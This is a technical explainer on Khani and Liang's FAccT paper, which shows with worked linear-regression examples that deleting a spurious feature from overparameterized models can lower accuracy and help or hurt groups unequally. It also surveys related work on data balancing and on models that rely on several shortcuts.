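# Fereshte Khani and Percy Liang on how removing spurious features can hurt accuracy and fairness

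## The question the paper asks, and its setup

A spurious feature is an input that correlates with the right answer in a dataset, although a prediction should not depend on it. In *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (2020), Fereshte Khani and Percy Liang of Stanford proved that deleting such a feature can lower a model's accuracy, and can help some groups while hurting others, even when the remaining inputs determine the answer exactly. This happens because there are too few labelled examples for the number of inputs, and the loss disappears once the examples cover every direction in which the inputs vary. They presented the paper at the 2021 ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency (FAccT).

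One reason to remove a feature is that a classifier may rely on it when it shouldn't. For example, a classifier that screens online comments for toxicity can score "I'm gay" and "I'm straight" differently, though the sentences differ only in the identity term. Image classifiers have a similar weakness. In a post on the paper for the Stanford AI Lab, Khani notes that ResNet-50, a widely used network, relies heavily on backgrounds, so a new background can change its label for the same object.

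The natural way to deal with a spurious feature is to remove it, by masking identity terms, cutting out the background, or training an internal representation from which the feature can't be predicted. Several teams found that this reduced accuracy, and that the drop varied widely between groups. This was unexpected because a spurious feature is by definition irrelevant to the task, so removing it should leave accuracy unchanged or improve it. Khani wants to know the cause because a developer who misdiagnoses the drop will spend effort on a remedy that cannot work. For example, sharper images help if the old ones were too blurred to show the object, but not if the training set is too small or too uniform.

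The question belongs to a line of work that Khani collected in her Stanford thesis, *Causes, measurement, and mitigation of loss discrepancy* (2021), which Liang supervised. Loss measures how wrong a prediction is, and loss discrepancy is a difference in loss between groups or between individuals. Other researchers had mostly traced it to a shortage of information about one group, such as fewer examples. The thesis adds two causes that need no such shortage, which are noise in the features and the assumptions built into a learning method that come into play when many models fit the data. Khani later worked at Microsoft and then OpenAI. Her homepage lists the FAccT paper under both fairness and robustness, the latter because it uses unlabelled data to protect a model against spurious features. She describes alignment as making models conform to human values and intentions, and hopes that people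 will develop language models together, as they do open-source software or Wikipedia, with tools for checking what each proposed change does. Khani and Ribeiro built the CoDev framework for this purpose in *Collaborative Development of NLP models* (2023), where a badly specified correction to a model can similarly create a shortcut that the framework has to deal with.

### When the core features are noisy

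Researchers already had two explanations for the drop in accuracy. One is that the core features, the inputs that ought to determine the answer, can be noisy or incomplete. The spurious feature then carries information that the model cannot get elsewhere, so even the best possible model does worse without it. In a blurred photograph, for example, the background may be the best clue to what the object is.

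In *Feature Noise Induces Loss Discrepancy Across Groups*, Khani and Liang (2020) had analysed how feature noise affects different groups. They made conditions as favourable as they could, with unlimited data, unbiased targets, one linear rule that holds for everybody, and random error of the same size in every person's features, but the losses still differed between groups.

The mechanism is an old one in statistics. Noise in a feature multiplies the regression slope by Var(z) / (Var(z) + Var(u)), where z is the true feature and u the noise. The shallower slope pulls predictions towards the population average, so predictions for a group whose average is far from the population's are too high or too low on average. In the paper's example, the target equals the true feature, the noise has variance 1, and two groups have means 1 and 4, with variances 0.5 and 1. With twice as many people in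 the first group, the fitted line has slope 8/11 and intercept 6/11. (One sentence of the paper reverses the ratio of group sizes, but only the ratio used here yields the line it reports.) The line underestimates the second group by 6/11 on average and overestimates the first by 3/11.

Now suppose the regression also receives the group label. Each group gets its own intercept, and the average error within each group drops to zero. By the paper's formulas, the squared error over the whole population falls from about 0.73 to 0.40. But two people with the same true feature now receive predictions that differ by 1.8 on average, only because they belong to different groups. Khani and Liang call the gap between the groups' average errors statistical loss discrepancy, and the gap between two otherwise identical people counterfactual loss discrepancy. Deleting the label removes the counterfactual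 discrepancy, but it brings back the statistical one and raises the overall error. More data cannot recover the lost accuracy, because the calculation already assumes infinite data.

Khani explains the result with a hiring problem in another post for the Stanford AI Lab. A fictional town wants to hire everyone whose skill is above 0 but sees only an exam score. If skill has mean −1 and standard deviation 1, and the exam noise also has standard deviation 1, the town makes the fewest mistakes with a cut-off score of 1. Someone from this population who scores slightly above 0 is more likely to be lucky than skilled. For a group with mean skill 0, the same formula gives a cut-off of 0. A learning method with infinite data finds both cut-offs, so equally skilled applicants from the two groups need different scores to be hired.

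Khani and Liang also added noise to three real datasets, on crime rates in US communities, the grades of law students and the grades of secondary-school students. None of the datasets meets the theory's assumptions, but noise still tended to open gaps between groups that differed in mean, variance or size. It barely changed the gap between men and women in the law-school data, where the two groups' average features are 0.42 apart on a standardized scale, compared with 5.62 for the racial groups in the crime data.

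### When removal damages the core features

The other explanation is that the removal process itself is at fault. A column can be deleted from a table without altering the rest of the data, but gender can't be removed from a photograph so cleanly. Khani's post on the FAccT paper includes a picture in which removing gender information also corrupted the weights and the bar, the objects that identify the sport.

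Later research has shown how easily this happens. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, studied methods that erase a concept, such as an author's gender, from a language model's internal representation of a text. These methods rely on a probe, a small classifier that predicts the concept from the representation. One method, null-space projection, removes the direction the probe uses from the representation, trains a new probe on what is left, and repeats. For this to work, the probe must use only the concept's own features.

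Kumar and colleagues proved that a probe trained to detect a concept can also rely on the task's features, even in a very easy case where the concept's features are separate from the task's and predict the concept perfectly. If the task's features also correlate with the concept among the examples nearest the probe's decision boundary, a probe trained to maximize its margin will put weight on them because that widens the margin. Projecting out the probe's direction then removes task information along with the concept, and enough repetitions can destroy everything in the representation.

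In their main test, they started with classifiers that did not use the concept at all, which a sound method would have left unchanged. On a synthetic text task, accuracy eventually fell to 50%, the same as guessing. On MultiNLI, where the task was to tell whether one sentence contradicts another, accuracy fell to the level of guessing whenever task and concept were at all correlated in the training data. Stopping early did not prevent the harm. In the synthetic task, when the task and concept labels agreed in 80% of examples, the classifier relied on the concept more when its accuracy began to drop than it had at the start.

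A gentler approach keeps every feature and penalizes the weights on suspect ones. Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo (2025), in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?*, analysed such penalties in a setting where some causes of the target are known and a pretrained network supplies the rest, mixed with shortcuts that nobody can tell apart from them. A penalty on squared weights shrinks the weights on both these causes and the shortcuts. A penalty on absolute weights favours solutions with few features, so it can keep a shortcut and drop a cause. In a synthetic test, it gave all the weight to one shortcut that could replace two real causes.

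On real data, a well-chosen penalty suppressed the shortcut and improved predictions for a set of coloured digits, but on MultiNLI the penalties strong enough to suppress it also hurt predictions. Only a penalty scaled to each feature's estimated causal effect passed the harder synthetic tests. But Hong and colleagues had set that effect to 0.001 for the shortcut and 1 for everything else, which nearly gave the method the answer.

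### A setup that rules out both

In the FAccT paper, Khani and Liang chose a setup that rules out both explanations. Each example has d core features, a list of numbers z, which determine the target exactly: y = θ*ᵀz. This is the sum of the features, each multiplied by its true weight in the list θ*. The spurious feature is another weighted sum of the same numbers, s = β*ᵀz. Neither equation includes noise, so s contains no information about y beyond what z already holds, which rules out the first explanation. Because s is a separate input, a developer can delete it without changing z, which rules out the second.

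This deletion is modest because it leaves features correlated with s in place, and since s is a sum of core features, anyone who knew β* could rebuild it from those features. The methods that Kumar and colleagues studied try to remove every usable trace of a concept, which is much harder. Khani and Liang's result is more striking because accuracy can fall even under such a mild removal.

Khani and Liang compare a full model, trained on the core features and the spurious feature, with a core model, trained only on the core features. Both are overparameterized, meaning that they have more adjustable weights than training examples, so many different sets of weights fit the training data perfectly. Khani and Liang assume that training finds the minimum-norm solution, which is the set of weights with the smallest sum of squares among those that fit exactly. They assume this because gradient descent,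 the standard training procedure, reaches this solution in linear regression when the weights start at zero, and researchers suspect that something similar happens in deep networks. Such a preference among models that fit the training data equally well is called an inductive bias.

In a toy case with two core features, the single training example has both features equal to 1 and a target of 2. The weights (2, 0), (0, 2) and (1, 1) all fit, with sums of squares 4, 4 and 2. No weights that fit have a smaller sum of squares than (1, 1), so the fitted model uses those. Suppose the true weights are (3, −1), which also fit the example. The true rule and the fitted model both give 6 when both features equal 3, but when the features are 2 and 0, the true answer is 6 and the model predicts 2.

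The training data cover the direction in which the two features move together, called a seen direction. They don't cover the direction in which one feature rises as the other falls, an unseen direction, so the minimum-norm core model predicts no change in the target along it. In general, when the data are noiseless, all of a fitted model's error comes from unseen directions. With enough varied examples, no unseen directions remain, and the core model and the full model both predict perfectly.

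The full model has one more weight, w, for the spurious feature s, and the rule now minimizes the sum of squares over all the weights, including w. Setting w to zero gives back the core model, so the full model's sum can never be larger, and it is often smaller because using s can reduce the sum needed to fit the same data. Both models match every training example, but they differ in their implicit assumptions about the directions not seen in training.

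In the theory, a group is a part of the population with its own distribution of core features. Khani and Liang treat this as a test distribution and summarize it by its covariance matrix Σ = E[zzᵀ], a table of how strongly the features vary and which vary together. The true weights are the same for everyone. In the toy case, predictions would be perfect for a group whose two features always move together, so all the error would occur in a group where they move apart.

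Khani and Liang measure performance in two ways. Error is the average loss on test examples, here the squared difference between prediction and target. Robust error is the average loss when the spurious feature s in each test example is set to the allowed value that gives the largest loss, or E[max over s′ of ℓ(y, M(z, s′))], where M is the model and ℓ the loss. The core model ignores s, so its two errors are equal. The full model may have low error but high robust error, like a toxicity classifier that is accurate on average but fails when one identity term is swapped for another. Removing s always eliminates this gap, but its effect on ordinary error depends on whether the target and s are related in the unseen directions as they are in the seen ones.

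## How removing a feature changes predictions on unseen data

To find out when removal hurts, Khani and Liang first work out which weights each model learns. Let Z be the matrix whose rows are the n training examples, with n smaller than the number of core features d. The seen directions are all linear combinations of the rows of Z. The matrix Π = Zᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹Z projects onto these directions, so Πv is the part of a vector v in the seen directions, and (I − Π)v is the part in the unseen ones.

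### The two solutions

The core model must fit the training targets exactly, so its weights θ satisfy Zθ = Zθ∗. This forces the seen part of θ to equal Πθ∗ but doesn't constrain the unseen part. The two parts are at right angles, so the sum of squared weights is the seen part's sum plus the unseen part's. The core model minimizes this total, so its unseen part is zero and its weights are Πθ∗.

The full model also has a weight w on the spurious feature. Because s = β∗ᵀz in every training example, its weights must satisfy Zθ + wZβ∗ = Zθ∗. For any fixed w, the core features have to supply whatever s does not, and by the same argument the smallest weights that do this are Π(θ∗ − wβ∗). The total to minimize is then

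‖Πθ∗ − wΠβ∗‖² + w² = θ∗ᵀΠθ∗ − 2w θ∗ᵀΠβ∗ + w²(1 + β∗ᵀΠβ∗).

This is a quadratic in w, and its minimum is at

ŵ = θ∗ᵀΠβ∗ / (1 + β∗ᵀΠβ∗).

The numerator measures how much the target's weights and the spurious feature's weights agree in the seen directions. If it is zero, the full model gives s zero weight and the two models are the same. Otherwise the full model uses s, because sharing weight with s lowers the sum of squared weights.

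The full model therefore predicts (Πθ∗ − ŵΠβ∗)ᵀz + ŵs. To compare it with the core model, replace s with β∗ᵀz, which gives

(Πθ∗ + ŵ(I − Π)β∗)ᵀz.

This last expression gives the full model's effective weights on the core features. In the seen directions, they match the core model's weights, and both are correct. In the unseen directions, the core model has weight zero and the full model has ŵβ∗. The training data contain no information about the true weights there, which are those of θ∗. Deleting s therefore replaces one guess about the unseen directions with another, and either may be closer to the truth.

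### An example with three features

Khani and Liang illustrate this with an example that has three core features, true weights θ∗ = [2, 2, 2] and spurious weights β∗ = [1, 2, −2]. The only training example is z = [1, 0, 0], so y = 2 and s = 1. Only the first feature is a seen direction.

The core model learns the weights [2, 0, 0], whose squares sum to 4. The full model learns [1, 0, 0] for the core features and ŵ = 1 for s, whose squares sum to 2. Its effective weights on the core features are [1, 0, 0] + [1, 2, −2] = [2, 2, −2]. The weight on the second feature happens to be exactly right, but the weight on the third has the wrong sign.

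When a test example's second feature is 1 and its other core features are 0, the true answer is 2. The full model predicts this correctly, but the core model predicts 0, a squared error of 4. When the third feature is the one that equals 1, the true answer and the core model's prediction are the same as before, but the full model predicts −2, a squared error of 16. Removing s therefore hurts groups that vary mainly on the second feature and helps groups that vary mainly on the third.

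The arXiv version of the paper and the post for the Stanford AI Lab both state this conclusion the wrong way round, although the weights they give are correct. The paper's general condition for the example also has a coefficient in the wrong place. For any group, the core model's error is the average of (2z₂ + 2z₃)², and the full model's is the average of (4z₃)². Removal therefore helps when

Σ₂₂ + 2Σ₂₃ < 3Σ₃₃,

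where Σ₂₂ and Σ₃₃ are the average squares of the second and third features in the group, and Σ₂₃ is the average of their product. The paper attaches the 3 to Σ₂₂ instead. This matters for a group in which both features have variance 1 and are uncorrelated. The core model's error is 8 and the full model's is 16, so removal halves the error, but the printed condition implies that it doesn't help.

The term Σ₂₃ appears because errors in the weights of two features can cancel. For example, in a group where the third feature always falls by as much as the second rises, the true answer never changes. The core model predicts this correctly even though both of its weights are wrong. The full model has one of the two weights correct, but it predicts 4 when the features are 1 and −1 and the answer is 0.

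### The general condition

Proposition 1, the paper's main result, extends this comparison to any weights, training set and group. The core model's mistake on an example is the part of the target that comes from unseen directions, θ∗ᵀ(I − Π)z. The full model's mistake is the same quantity minus ŵ times the unseen part of the spurious feature, β∗ᵀ(I − Π)z. Squaring both, averaging over the group and subtracting gives

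Error(full) − Error(core) = ŵ²B − 2ŵA,

where A = θ∗ᵀ(I − Π)Σ(I − Π)β∗ and B = β∗ᵀ(I − Π)Σ(I − Π)β∗. A is the group's average product of the unseen parts of the target and the spurious feature, so it is positive when they tend to move together. B is the average square of the unseen part of the spurious feature.

Removal increases the error when this difference is negative, which requires two things:

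- θ∗ᵀΠβ∗ and A have the same sign, so the target and the spurious feature are related in the same way in the seen and the unseen directions.
- |ŵ| < 2|A| / B, so the weight on the spurious feature is not too large for the relation in the unseen directions.

Equivalently, A/B is the weight on s that would best predict the group's unseen variation. The full model uses ŵ and the core model in effect uses 0, and whichever is closer to A/B has the lower error. In the example, A/B is 1 for a group that varies only on the second feature, which equals the full model's weight. For a group that varies only on the third, A/B is −1, so the core model has the lower error.

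A smaller example from the paper shows that the sign alone does not determine which model does better. It has two core features, with θ∗ = [2, 2] and β∗ = [1, α], and one training example, [1, 0]. The full model again gives s a weight of 1, so its effective weight on the unseen second feature is α. The true weight is 2 and the core model's is 0, so the full model does better only if α is between 0 and 4. If α is 5, the full model's weight has the right sign but is too large, and its squared error for a unit of the second feature is 9, against 4 for the core model.

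The group's distribution affects A and B through Σ, but ŵ depends only on the training data and the true weights. A trained model therefore applies the same ŵ to every group, but removing s can still help one group and hurt another if they vary in different unseen directions.

The formula for ŵ also implies that the units of the spurious feature matter. Suppose a developer doubles every value of s in the three-feature example. This adds no information, but s can now make the same contribution with a smaller weight, so the minimum-norm full model relies on it more. The new ŵ is 0.8, and the effective weights become [2, 3.2, −3.2]. The full model's squared error rises from 0 to 1.44 for a unit of the second feature, and from 16 to about 27 for a unit of the third. The core model does not change. How deleting a feature affects accuracy therefore depends partly on the feature's scale.

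### What more data changes

More varied training data cover directions that were previously unseen. The table applies the formulas to the three-feature example with different training sets. Only the first row is in the paper.

| Features seen in training, one per example | ŵ | Core model's weights | Full model's effective weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | [2, 0, 0] | [2, 2, −2] |
| First and second | 1 | [2, 2, 0] | [2, 2, −2] |
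| First and third | −1/3 | [2, 0, 2] | [2, −2/3, 2] |
| All three | 0.2 | [2, 2, 2] | [2, 2, 2] |

The third row shows that extra data can reverse the effect of removal on a group. When the training data covered only the first feature, the full model predicted perfectly for people who vary on the second feature, and removing s hurt them. The added example covers the third feature and contains no information about the second. It makes ŵ negative, because s and the target move in opposite directions along the third feature. The full model's squared error for a unit of the second feature rises from 0 to about 7.1, compared with 4 for the core model, so removing s now helps these people.

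Once the data cover every direction, Π is the identity matrix and both models have zero error. Removing s then does not reduce accuracy, unlike in Khani and Liang's feature-noise paper.

But the full model does not necessarily stop using the spurious feature. With Π = I, its weight on s is

ŵ = θ∗ᵀβ∗ / (1 + ‖β∗‖²),

which is zero only if θ∗ᵀβ∗ is zero. In the example it is 2/10, or 0.2, with weights [1.8, 1.6, 2.4] on the core features. These give the right answer as long as s has its usual relation to z. If someone raises s by 5 and leaves the core features alone, the prediction rises by 1 although the true answer stays the same. This is a deduction from the paper's formula rather than a result that Khani and Liang state, since their theory assumes fewer examples than features. It means that a developer can't conclude from a vanishing accuracy gap that the full model has become robust.

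This reliance on s persists however much data there are only because s is an exact function of z, so many sets of weights fit equally well. If s also varied in ways that z didn't determine, and the data covered that variation, only one set of weights would fit the noiseless targets, and it would give s zero weight.

### Other analyses of overparameterized models

The preference for small weights is also central to an earlier explanation of why large models rely on spurious features. In *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020), Sagawa, Koh and colleagues, including Liang, studied worst-group error, the error in whichever group a model handles worst. In their example, a classifier that tells waterbirds from landbirds was wrong on 3% of images overall, but on 40% of the waterbirds photographed against land, a rare combination in the training data.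 A common remedy is to make such minority examples count more in training. This worked for small models, but with overparameterized ones the worst-group error stayed high even as the average error improved.

Sagawa and colleagues analysed a linear classifier with a noisy core feature, a spurious feature and many pure noise features. An overparameterized model can use the noise features to memorize individual examples, but each memorized example increases the size of its weights. If the model relies on the spurious feature, it has to memorize the minority examples, where that feature is misleading. If it relies on the core feature, it has to memorize the examples in every group where noise makes that feature misleading. When the minority is small and the spurious feature is much less noisy than the core feature, relying on the spurious feature takes less memorizing and therefore smaller weights.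 Under such conditions, they proved that worst-group error is at least 2/3 for a sufficiently overparameterized model, but below 1/4 for an underparameterized one, which cannot memorize and has to learn the core feature.

Their remedy was to discard majority examples until the groups were balanced. Relying on the core feature then requires less memorizing, and larger models lowered worst-group error instead of raising it. However, discarding data tends to raise average error.

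Khani and Liang's result does not depend on memorization or noise. It also differs from the analysis by Sagawa and colleagues, in which relying on the spurious feature harms the minority. Under Proposition 1, a small group can lose accuracy when a developer removes s to help that group, because a group's size matters only through the directions its members add to the training data.

However, overparameterization is more harmful in some kinds of models than in others. *How does overparametrization affect performance on minority groups?* (2022) confirms that in linear regression with a strong signal, accuracy for the minority worsens as the model grows. The paper also studies random-feature models, which pass the inputs through a fixed random layer and fit a linear regression to the results. These models are closer to neural networks because the number of weights does not depend on the number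 of inputs.

Bombari and Mondelli (2025), in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression*, used both kinds of model to study how regularization, here a penalty on the sum of squared weights, affects reliance on spurious features. They measured reliance by keeping an example's spurious features, replacing its core features with those of an unrelated example, and checking whether the prediction still followed the original target. For example, reliance is positive if a model is given a truck against a boat's blue background and its output still tends towards "boat".

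Bombari and Mondelli found that this reliance averages zero in linear regression with no penalty and enough data to determine the weights. This agrees with the full-coverage limit above, because they assume that the spurious features are not an exact function of the core features. The best-fitting weights are then unique and differ from the true ones only because of random noise in the targets.

As a penalty on large weights increases from zero, the test loss at first falls, because smaller weights fit less of the noise, but reliance on the spurious features rises. Bombari and Mondelli proved that, with enough data and with uncorrelated core features of equal variance, reliance is positive and still rising at the penalty that minimizes test loss. A developer who tunes the penalty for accuracy therefore gets a model that uses the spurious features. This improves predictions as long as boats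 in the test images also tend to have blue backgrounds. The proof compares penalties rather than models with and without the spurious features, so it does not directly show that deleting those features would lower accuracy.

The result also applies to models trained without deliberate regularization. Bombari and Mondelli showed that a heavily overparameterized random-feature model with no penalty makes nearly the same predictions as a linear regression with a penalty. The size of this hidden penalty depends on the ratio of inputs to examples and on how non-linear the random layer is. In a simulation with 2,000 examples and 400 core inputs, the hidden penalty was about 0.05 with a standard non-linear function, and the model clearly relied on the spurious features. With a nearly linear function, the penalty was about 0.005 and the model relied on them almost not at all. An ordinary two-layer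 network, trained on coloured digits and on photographs of boats and trucks, also kept relying on spurious features when the explicit penalty was close to zero.

In all of these linear and random-feature models, the features are fixed before training, whereas a neural network also learns which features to compute. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (2026) analyses this process in a two-layer network trained to tell whether two inputs differ. No weighted sum of the inputs can solve this task, but a spurious feature that correlates with the answer gives the network a linear shortcut. When the shortcut is present, the network fails to learn the task from a number of examples that would otherwise be enough.

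## Why balanced data or removing one feature of several gives no guarantee

Proposition 1 depends on which directions the training data cover and which ones a group varies in, and a developer rarely knows either. Khani and Liang proved that neither of two simpler conditions guarantees that removing the spurious feature s is safe. The first is that s and the target y depend on separate core features, as when the background of a photograph determines s and the foreground determines y. The second is that the dataset is balanced, meaning that s and y are statistically independent.

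### When separate features determine s and y

Corollary 1 applies when there are at least four core features and fewer than d − 1 training examples. Unless β∗ is a multiple of θ∗, there is a training set for which removing s lowers the error on one test set and raises it on another.

The proof uses three directions. All the training examples lie along the first, where y and s rise together, so the full model gives s a positive weight ŵ. The two test sets lie along directions at right angles to the first, which the model hasn't seen in training. The full model's guess is better than the core model's guess of zero in the test direction where y and s again rise together, and worse in the one where y falls as s rises. The full model could still overshoot in the favourable direction if ŵ were too large, so the proof makes ŵ as small as necessary by lengthening the training examples in a way that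 affects neither y nor s.

A small example, which is not in the paper, shows this happening with separate features. Let θ∗ = [1, 0, 1, 0] and β∗ = [0, 1, 0, 1], so that the first and third features determine the target and the second and fourth determine s. The only training example is [1, 1, 0, 0]. Its first two features are equal, so it is impossible to tell from this example which one determines the target. The core model learns [1/2, 1/2, 0, 0], and the full model gives s a weight of 1/3, which makes its effective weights [1/3, 2/3, 0, 1/3]. The target is 1 for both [0, 0, 1, 1] and [1, −1, 0, 0]. The core model predicts 0 for both, while the full model predicts 1/3 for the first and −1/3 for the second. Removing s therefore increases the error on the first and reduces it on the second.

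In the exception, θ∗ = cβ∗, so the target is c times the spurious feature s, and c is the ideal weight for s in every direction. The full model's weight is c · q / (1 + q), where q = β∗ᵀΠβ∗. This always lies between 0 and c, so the full model never overshoots and removing s never helps.

### When the data are balanced

Balancing the data is a common recommendation. For toxicity classifiers, one proposal is to add comments until each identity term appears equally often in toxic and non-toxic ones. Balancing controls only the list of s values and the list of y values in a dataset. Corollary 2 applies whenever these two lists are not multiples of each other and there are at least four core features and fewer examples than features. It shows that some choice of core features for the training set and two test sets, all with these same lists, makes removing s help on one test set and hurt on the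 other.

To see why balance is not enough, write S and Y for the two lists. The full model's weight on s is then

ŵ = Sᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹Y / (1 + Sᵀ(ZZᵀ)⁻¹S).

If s and y both average zero, balance makes SᵀY zero. But the formula has (ZZᵀ)⁻¹ between Sᵀ and Y, so its result can still be nonzero. The entries of ZZᵀ measure how similar the examples' core features are to one another. Suppose s takes the values 1, 1, −1, −1 and y the values 1, −1, 1, −1, so the data are balanced. The proof's construction sets the first core feature equal to s in training and the second equal to y − s, so y is their sum. The core model gives the first feature a weight of 1. The full model gives that feature and s a weight of 1/2 each, because splitting the weight halves the sum of squares.

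Khani and Liang give an example with θ∗ = [1, 0, 1, 0] and β∗ = [1, 1, −1, −1]. The training examples are [1, 0, 0, 0], with y = 1, and [0, 1, 0, 0], with y = 0. Both have s = 1, so the data are trivially balanced, since a constant is independent of everything. The core model learns [1, 0, 0, 0]. The full model gives s a weight of 1/3, and its effective weights are [1, 0, −1/3, −1/3]. The table compares the two models' predictions on two pairs of test examples, only the first of which is in the paper.

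| Test example | s | y | Core model | Full model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 2, 1, 0] | 1 | 1 | 0 | −1/3 |
| [0, 2, 0, 1] | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1/3 |
| [0, −2, 1, −4] | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| [−1, −1, 1, −4] | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |

On the first pair, the core model has a mean squared error of 1/2 and the full model 17/18. On the second pair, the full model is exactly right and the core model is off by 1 each time. The values of s and y are the same in training and in both pairs, so a developer could not use any statistic computed from them to decide whether to remove s. However, the second pair is contrived so that the full model's errors in the weights on the third and fourth features cancel.

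### Two guarantees

Removal has a guaranteed effect in two cases. It never raises the error if separate features determine s and y and the group's covariance matrix is the identity (Corollary 3). This is because θ∗ᵀβ∗ is zero when the features are separate. The product is the sum of a seen part and an unseen part, so if one is positive the other is negative. Any relation between s and y that the full model learns in training is therefore reversed, on balance, in the unseen directions. In the earlier example with separate features, a group with identity covariance has an error of 2 under the full model and 1.5 under the core model.

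An identity covariance matrix means every core feature has the same variance and is uncorrelated with the others. Real groups are unlikely to meet this condition. In photographs, for instance, neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated.

Proposition 2 needs no such condition, but it concerns robust error, which is the error when s takes its worst value for each example. If the length of z is at most γ and s can be anything between −γ‖β∗‖ and γ‖β∗‖, the core model's robust error is never higher than the full model's. For any example, the full model makes the same prediction as the core model when s is β∗ᵀΠz. This value is within the allowed range, so the full model's error at the worst value of s must be at least as large as the core model's error. (The paper's proof uses β∗ᵀ(I − Π)z instead, a slip that does not affect the result.) A developer who cares only about changes in s can therefore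 remove it safely in this linear setting.

### How much this counts against balancing

Khani and Liang conclude that a balanced dataset does not guarantee a robust model, and that practitioners should consider other features as well. The first conclusion follows because one bad case refutes a guarantee. But Corollary 2 doesn't show how often bad cases occur, and its proof can use whatever core features produce them. It also compares two models trained on the same balanced data, rather than one trained on balanced data and one trained on unbalanced data, so it is not evidence that balancing is useless.

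Experiments suggest that balancing often helps but may not be enough. In *Mind the Graph When Balancing Data for Fairness or Robustness*, Schrouff, Bellot and colleagues (2024) trained networks to tell small handwritten digits from large ones, in images where the colour of a noisy strip correlated with the answer. Balancing the data raised accuracy in the worst group from 38.0% to 83.6%. When they added a green cross whose position also correlated with the answer, and balanced only the colour, worst-group accuracy was only 55.5%. They also predicted blond hair in CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs in which blond hair is much rarer among men. Balancing by gender raised worst-group accuracy from 31.4% to 67.4%, still well below the overall accuracy of 83.9%.

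Schrouff and colleagues also proved that balancing is sufficient if, in the balanced data, the core part of the input contains all the useful information about the target and is independent of the spurious factor among examples with the same target. The green cross breaks the first condition because it carries extra information about the target. These conditions are about the whole distribution, so a failure of this kind can persist even with unlimited data. The failure Khani and Liang describe comes from directions that a small dataset misses, so a developer who balances a small dataset has to consider both.

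*On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing* (2022) points out that a text dataset can be balanced for every single word while pairs of words still predict the label. Balancing the pairs too can remove the signal a model is supposed to learn. *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?* (2022) adds that balancing works for words that are irrelevant to the label, but not for words that affect it in combination with others, as "not" does in a review. For such words, a model may also need more examples of the rare combinations.

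### Removing one spurious feature of several

Real data usually contain more than one spurious feature, and a developer may know about only one. Khani and Liang extend their analysis to features s₁, …, sₖ, each with its own weights βⁱ. By Proposition 3, the minimum-norm model gives the i-th one the weight

ŵᵢ = (θ∗ᵀΠβⁱ − Σⱼ≠ᵢ ŵⱼ βⁱᵀΠβʲ) / (1 + βⁱᵀΠβⁱ).

The sum in the numerator is what the other spurious features already contribute to the fit. Deleting one of them removes its term, which raises ŵᵢ if that feature had a positive weight and was positively related to sᵢ in the seen directions.

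In the paper's example, θ∗ = [2, 2, 2], β¹ = [1, −3, 0], β² = [1, 0, −3], and the only training example is [1, 0, 0], where the target is 2 and both spurious features are 1. The smallest weights that fit are 2/3 on the first core feature and 2/3 on each spurious feature. After a developer deletes s₂, the smallest weights that fit are 1 on the first core feature and 1 on s₁. The model is now more sensitive to s₁, because a change of 1 in s₁ alone moves the prediction by 1 instead of 2/3.

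The effective weights on the core features go from [2, −2, −2] to [2, −3, 0]. For a unit of the second feature, the squared error rises from 16 to 25, and for a unit of the third it falls from 16 to 4. If the developer also removes s₁, the effective weights become [2, 0, 0] and both errors are 4. For people who vary mainly on the second feature, removing one spurious feature is worse than removing neither, and removing both is best.

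When two spurious features are negatively rather than positively related, removing one can make the model less sensitive to the other. Suppose the data cover two core features, z₁ and z₂, the target is their sum, and the spurious features are s₁ = 2z₁ − z₂ and s₂ = 2z₂ − z₁. These spurious features are negatively related in the seen directions, and the model gives each a weight of 1/2. Deleting s₂ lowers the weight on s₁ to 1/6.

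Khani and Liang tested the idea on CelebA, using a small neural network that predicted whether a celebrity was wearing lipstick. One version received two spurious features, hair colour and earrings, and the other received only earrings. Deleting hair colour widened the gap between accuracy and robust accuracy from 15.4 to 16.8 points, so the network relied more on earrings. Accuracy for people with earrings but no lipstick, the worst group, fell from 37.0% to 33.3%. It rose slightly for people with both and for people with neither. The effect was in the predicted direction but small.

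In the paper's table for this test, the labels mention a necklace and the caption mentions lipstick as an input, but the text mentions earrings. The text is probably right, because the version without hair colour has the same results as the earrings model in the paper's main experiment.

### The Whac-a-Mole effect

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) found much larger effects in image classifiers and gave the problem its name. It introduced UrbanCars, a dataset of composite images for classifying cars as city or country cars. In the training images, the background and an object beside the car, such as a fire hydrant or a cow, each match the type of car 95% of the time. An ordinary network was 97.6% accurate on images like these. Its accuracy dropped by about 15 points when only the background was misleading, 11 when only the object was, and 69 when both were.

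Li and colleagues then balanced the data by object, discarding images until the groups were equal in size. This eliminated the drop for misleading objects, but the drop for misleading backgrounds rose from 15.4 to 60.2 points. Some of that increase may be due to the much smaller training set. But a method that kept all the images and gave more weight to the group with the highest loss also increased the drop for misleading backgrounds, to 31.4 points. Balancing both features at once kept both drops under 7 points, but overall accuracy fell to 71.1%.

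Judging from the reported figures, balancing the object cut accuracy from 82.2% to 32.9% when only the background was misleading, but raised it from 28.8% to 30.7% in the worst case, when both features were misleading. Li and colleagues left a theoretical explanation to future work, and *MiMu* (2025), which presents a method for reducing reliance on several shortcuts, still described how shortcuts interact as unknown.

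In *Peel, Don't Whack*, Alavi (2026) derived both patterns in a simplified linear classifier. Each input has one core feature and several shortcuts, all of which push the prediction towards one of two labels. The strength of each push is called its salience. A developer covers a shortcut by editing the training inputs so that the shortcut varies at random, for example by swapping backgrounds, and the trained model then ignores it. For a given group, let M be the salience of the core feature, plus the total salience of the uncovered shortcuts that point to the right label, minus the total salience of those that point to the wrong one. The model classifies the group correctly exactly when M is positive.

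Covering a helpful shortcut with salience sⱼ lowers M by sⱼ, so the group goes from correct to incorrect exactly when 0 < M ≤ sⱼ. In the worst group, every uncovered shortcut is misleading, so covering one raises M, and worst-group accuracy cannot fall. Every group is correct once the core feature's salience exceeds the total salience of the uncovered shortcuts.

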